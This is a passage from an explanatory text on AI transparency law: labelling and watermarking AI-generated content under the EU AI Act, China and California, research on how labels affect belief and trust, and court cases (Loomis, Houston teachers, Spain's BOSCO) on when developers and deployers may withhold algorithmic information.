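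Even then, the lack of a mark will not prove that a person made the content. It may come from a model that never added a mark, or someone may have removed the mark. Forensic detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content, but the code's drafters did not consider these detectors mature enough to rely on.

### Why people also need a label

Paragraph 117 of the guidelines prohibits deployers from relying on the provider's mark instead of labelling a deepfake. People must be able to notice the label without using special tools or taking any other action. Someone who scrolls past a fake video of a politician without suspecting it is fake has the greatest need for the label and no reason to run a detector.

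Marks are useful to platforms and fact-checkers, who can search millions of files for them. They can also last longer than a label, which anyone can crop out of a picture.

The main element of the label in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is the letters "AI". The code's web page provides an optional icon in three variants. On an image, the label might go in the top right corner. On a video, it must appear at the beginning and after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible, because people may start watching halfway through or see only a clip. An audio-only deepfake generally needs a short spoken disclaimer.

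### China and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which its internet regulator and three other authorities issued in March 2025, also distinguish visible labels from hidden ones. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, postponed the start of California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) from 1 January 2026 to August 2026.

| | EU, Article 50 | China | California, SB 942 as amended |
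|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Providers, for audio, images, video and text | Providers, in the file's metadata | Providers with over 1 million monthly users, for images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | Providers, where content could confuse people; anyone who posts AI content must declare it | Providers must let users add one |
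| Platforms | The Commission encourages them to preserve marks | Must check for marks and label what they find | Large ones must detect provenance data and show it to users from 2027 |

Unlike Article 50, China's rules cover private individuals who post deepfakes. They also require platforms to label AI-generated content. If a platform finds a hidden mark, it must add a notice that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark, but the user has declared the content or the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the content as possibly or suspectedly AI-generated. This should catch more fakes than the EU's approach, but it also gives platforms a reason to examine everything people post, and some of the "suspected" labels will be wrong.

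California's law lets users decide whether to add a visible label, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it off. From 2028 it will also require makers of new cameras and phones to offer a hidden mark for genuine recordings. That could eventually help more than marking fakes, because honest photographers, unlike forgers, want to keep their marks.

### What notices do to belief

Labels seem to have little effect when the content is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage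 points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. But the labels did not significantly change how far people's views shifted, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

In experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People assumed that AI had done all the work without supervision. These results may differ from those of the study on policy arguments because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas readers of a policy argument can consider the reasons.

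Deepfakes are the most worrying case. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning.

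### What happens to content without a label

If people get used to labels, they may start to treat unlabelled content as genuine. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), with more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged claims that came with either AI-generated or human-made images. The study found three effects:

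- False claims with an AI image were less credible when the image had a label.
- True claims with an AI image were also less credible when it had a label.
- False claims with a human-made image became more credible when other images had labels.

The last effect would help anyone who posts an old photograph of a flood and claims it shows a flood from yesterday. The photograph is real, so no AI law requires a label, and labels on other pictures make this one look more trustworthy. More complete labelling could make the problem worse, because people would have more reason to assume that an unlabelled picture is not AI-generated, and might wrongly conclude that the claim beside it is true.

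### What disclosure costs the honest

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. Those disclosing included professors, job applicants, designers and investment funds. Different wordings did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but did not disappear.

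News organisations face the same problem. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2025) showed Americans AI-generated news articles and found that those who saw an AI label considered the news less trustworthy, though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources largely offset this loss of trust. A newspaper that has to label an AI summary of a council meeting could therefore limit the loss by linking to the minutes.

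The clearest evidence about actual behaviour comes from an older field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, some through an automated voice agent. When the agent did not disclose that it was automated, it sold as well as skilled employees. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Disclosing it later in the call reduced the drop, but an EU company could not do this because Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the first interaction. Customers are more used to AI now, so the effect may well be smaller.

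Most of the other experiments were surveys in which people saw a label for a few minutes and had nothing at stake. These surveys can't show how people will respond after years of seeing the same icon. People may learn what it means, or they may stop noticing it, as they did with cookie banners.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people who use AI lose even more trust when somebody else reveals it than when they disclose it themselves. Whether they are better off staying silent therefore depends on the risk of exposure. A designer who would lose 10 clients by disclosing and 20 by being exposed is better off staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Machine-readable marks raise that chance, so they make visible labels more likely.

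### Should labels have to protect people?

These results support an argument against relying on labels:

1. Legislators justify labels mainly as a protection against deception and manipulation.
2. People who see and believe a label are often influenced about as much as before, or still influenced by something they know to be fake.
3. Labels also make true claims less credible, lend credibility to some false ones and penalise honest users of AI.
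4. So labels inform people without protecting them, and may do some harm.

One reply is that people are owed the truth about whom or what they are dealing with, regardless of how they use it. A patient may want to know that a trainee will perform an operation, and the hospital should tell them even if nearly every patient agrees to it. Bontcheva and colleagues take a similar view of labels on deepfakes and published text, which they intend to show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. On this view, the sales experiment is a reason to require disclosure, because many customers would not have bought from a machine if they had known, and the company took that choice away by not telling them.

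The reply works well for chatbots and phone agents. It also changes how to read the persuasion study. If an AI system gives good reasons for paying student athletes, those reasons are as good as they would be coming from a person, and a reader who finds them convincing has not been harmed. A label that leaves opinions unchanged has failed only if readers should have discounted the message.

It works much less well for deepfakes. A video of a confession is evidence only if the confession happened, so a viewer who learns that the video is fake should give it no weight. Viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments were told the video was fake, as they were entitled to be, but it still harmed the person shown. Telling viewers the truth does not satisfy that person's separate interest.

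The law has to do more than require labels on such content. It can make the content illegal, require platforms to remove it or give the victim a claim against whoever made it. A label on a sexual image made without consent would do almost nothing for the person it shows, and the EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images already goes further than labelling.

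## When a developer or deployer may withhold information

Explanations, training data, technical details and risk records often reveal things a company wants to hide, while telling people that a chatbot is a machine rarely does. Companies and public bodies that refuse to disclose such material usually do so for one of four reasons: trade secrets, security, other people's privacy, or the risk that people will game a system once they know its rules.

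### Trade secrets

This ground bears most on algorithmic transparency, because a model's workings are what the seller sells.

1. A good model is expensive to build.
2. A competitor who learned how it worked could copy it cheaply.
3. Companies that expect rivals to copy their models will invest less in them.
4. So the law should let companies keep the workings secret.

The second premise is true of source code and trained parameters, but less true of the information most people ask for. A loan applicant who learns they were refused because of a missed payment can't use that to rebuild the lender's model. Disclosing a model's error rates for self-employed people might embarrass its seller if the rates are high, but it wouldn't help a rival build a good model. Companies also sometimes claim secrecy without identifying a secret, which is partly why xAI failed to get an injunction against California's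 training data law.

Each explanation reveals a little of the model. The leaflet formula contains only three numbers, and a rival could work them all out from the letters sent to three suitably different applicants, if each letter gave the income, missed payments and score. A model made of a thousand decision trees would take far more letters. The risk is therefore small when a lender writes to each applicant separately, and much larger if it runs a website that explains decisions on any number of invented applications.

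### Two secret scores in American courts

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited the assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. The tool's developer, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not check the assessment's accuracy.

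The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

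The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his number of earlier arrests, and that the score had not determined his sentence. Neither reason is very convincing. Correct answers don't show that the software combined them sensibly, and the evidence that the score wasn't decisive included the judge's own later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who supported the result, called the court's lack of understanding of the tool "a significant problem". The warnings don't solve it, because a judge can learn from them to be careful with a score but not how far to discount it.

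The teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district rated them using scores from a private company, SAS, which compared their students' test progress with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its software secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never checked the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. Even their expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

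The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure continue and rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational. The case then settled without a final ruling that the district had violated the Constitution. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

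The judge did not think SAS had to reveal anything. If a public body bases serious decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", though SAS might lose a customer as a result. Because their policies can be overturned, public bodies have a strong reason to demand access before they sign a contract.

### Security and the BOSCO code

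The argument from security is that attackers can find a system's weaknesses more easily if they know how it works, and its owner can't fix every weakness in time, so the owner should keep the details secret. This argument applies most strongly to governance transparency, because risk assessments and incident reports describe weaknesses directly.

Spain's Supreme Court considered this argument in a case about BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Power companies enter an applicant's details and BOSCO normally returns a yes or a no, without reasons. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, first demanded the source code in 2018. A year later it revealed errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* (2025). The government described how the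 program worked but refused to release the code, citing its copyright and a report by the national cryptology centre, which said that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more severe.

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's source code. The court accepted that copyright and security were legitimate interests but held that they had to be weighed against the public's interest in access. Copyright counted for less because the state had created BOSCO for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. The security risk exists for all source code, so accepting it automatically would exempt every government program from the transparency law. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses for the owner to fix, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. A description was not enough because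 only the code would show whether BOSCO applied the legal conditions exactly.

The court's objection applies to secrecy based on a general fear of attack, but not to secrecy about a specific, unfixed weakness. A developer that finds a prompt that makes its model give instructions for a weapon should keep the prompt secret. It can still disclose that it found such a prompt, how serious the problem was and when it fixed it. California's SB 53 similarly lets developers redact their published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the originals for five years.

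| | Loomis | Houston | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Gave a judge a risk score | Gave a district grounds for dismissing teachers | Decided who got a discount |
| Who owned the secret | A private company | A private company | The state |
| What people could check | Their answers, but not the calculation | Too little to verify a score | A general description of the program |
| Result | Judges may consider the score, with limits and warnings | The claim of unfair procedure could continue | The state must give Civio the code |

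The courts accepted less secrecy where the system had more influence on the outcome. But the cases also rest on different law, since Loomis and the teachers relied on a constitutional right to fair treatment, while Civio relied on the public's right to government information. None of the three courts ordered a private company to reveal a trade secret. Neither right would normally help someone refused a loan by a private lender, who has to rely on data protection or consumer credit law instead.

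The BOSCO ruling would also be less useful for a model that learns from data. BOSCO's code is meant to translate legal rules into instructions, so a programmer can compare the two. A neural network's code reveals little about its decisions, because what it has learned is in its parameters. An outsider would need to run the model to test it. Even in the BOSCO case, Civio was still waiting at the end of 2025 for the government to deliver the code it had a right to see.

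### Other people's privacy

Privacy is an argument for withholding information, and it applies most to data transparency. Training data often contains facts about people who never agreed to let strangers see them, and disclosure can expose those people. Privacy is a good reason for a lender not to publish the records of past borrowers, but a poor reason to withhold the number of borrowers or the source of the records.

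Privacy can also be a reason to limit explanations, because a detailed explanation may reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model often fits its training records better than new ones, so it tends to be more certain about them, and small changes to them may affect its output less. Someone who already has a person's details can submit them to the model and look for these signs. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that some feature attributions make this easier, because they show how sensitive the output is to each detail.

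Finding a person's record in a model's training data can harm them, depending on the data. It matters little that someone was among a million ordinary borrowers, but if the data came only from people who had gone bankrupt, finding a person's record in it would reveal their bankruptcy.

This attack requires the other person's details and a way to get explanations about that person. A lender gives an attacker little opportunity if it checks applicants' identities and explains to each applicant only the decision about them. Privacy is therefore a reason to control who receives an explanation and how much numerical detail it contains, but it rarely justifies refusing to tell applicants the reasons for a decision about them. Nor did privacy justify the Spanish government's withholding of BOSCO's source code, which contained no personal data. A trained model's parameters, however, can retain traces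 of individual records.

### Gaming the score

Lenders also worry that applicants who know the rules will change whatever the score measures without becoming more likely to repay. The score would then predict repayment less accurately, and honest borrowers would pay for the extra defaults through higher interest rates. This argument applies most to explainability, because a counterfactual explanation tells applicants exactly what would get them approved.

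Suppose an applicant earns €40,000 and has one missed payment. Under the leaflet formula they score 520, and they need 560.

| What the applicant does | New score | Are they a better risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a job that pays €20,000 more | 560 | Yes |
| Claims to earn €20,000 more than they do | 560 | No |
| Pays on time until the missed payment drops off their file | 580 | Probably |
| Persuades a creditor to delete a genuine missed payment | 580 | No |

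The lender should want applicants to find a better job or pay on time, and fewer of them will if they don't know that it would help. It can catch false income claims by asking for payslips. Deleted records are hard to detect, but a lender that worries about them could get payment histories from more than one source. Secrecy also puts honest first-time applicants at a disadvantage, because they have to guess at the rules, while a broker who sees hundreds of decisions can work out many of them and sell the advice.

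The argument for withholding information is much stronger when a system looks for people who are trying to avoid detection. If a tax office announced that it checked every deduction above €5,000, many people would claim just under that amount. The office can reasonably keep the threshold secret and still publish how often its checks flag innocent people. Anyone it accuses also needs to know the facts alleged against them, but the office can usually disclose those without revealing the threshold.

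### Graded access

All four grounds are reasons to keep certain information from certain people. The usual answer is therefore to give different people different amounts of it. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, traces this idea through the legal literature on the GDPR, where scholars call it layered or qualified transparency. Applied to the lender, it might look like this:

| Who | What they receive | What they don't receive |
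|---|---|---|
| The public | The system's purpose, main factors and error rates, and a note of what the company has withheld | Code, parameters and individual records |
| The refused applicant | Their own data, the actual reasons and what would have changed the outcome | Other people's data and the full model |
| A regulator, a court or an expert bound to secrecy | The model, code, logs and test results, as far as the case requires | Anything unrelated to the case |

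The EU's top court adopted part of this arrangement in Dun & Bradstreet, when it required companies to submit disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. The Tribunal Supremo similarly suggested that, for BOSCO, the government could make Civio sign a confidentiality agreement, or forbid it to share the code or use it for other purposes.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, certification bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article binds the people who receive the information, so a company can't use it as a reason to refuse an inspector. It also doesn't set what a lender, for example, may withhold from a loan applicant.

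Police, migration and asylum authorities get more protection. If they develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical files must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them.

### What the public must take on trust

Under graded access, someone who reads the lender's public summary must trust that it matches the confidential file, that an authority has read the file, and that the authority understood it. The American cases show that public bodies do not always check or understand the systems they rely on. The Houston district had authority over its teachers' scores but never checked them, and Wisconsin's highest court ruled on a tool although one of its justices said the court did not understand it. The Tribunal Supremo gave the lack of an independent supervisor as one reason outsiders needed BOSCO's code. A government could now argue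 that the AI Act's supervisors make such access unnecessary, but the argument would be convincing only if the supervisors inspected the systems.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether authorities are inspecting AI systems properly. If an authority publishes nothing about a lender, it may have found no problems, or it may not have inspected the lender at all. Authorities could publish which systems they inspected, which tests they ran and whether each system passed, without revealing any code. They could also let critics nominate one of the experts who see the confidential material, so that the public would not depend entirely on people chosen by the authority or the company.

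Another safeguard would stop a company from showing inspectors a better model than the one it used. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations use cryptography to commit to their software in advance. A lender, for example, could publish a hash of its model, a short code computed from the model, on the day it starts using it. Competitors could learn nothing useful about the model from the hash. If an applicant complained two years later, a court could compute the hash of the model that the lender handed over and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the lender had handed over the model it committed to. The court would still need the lender's logs to confirm that this model had scored the applicant.
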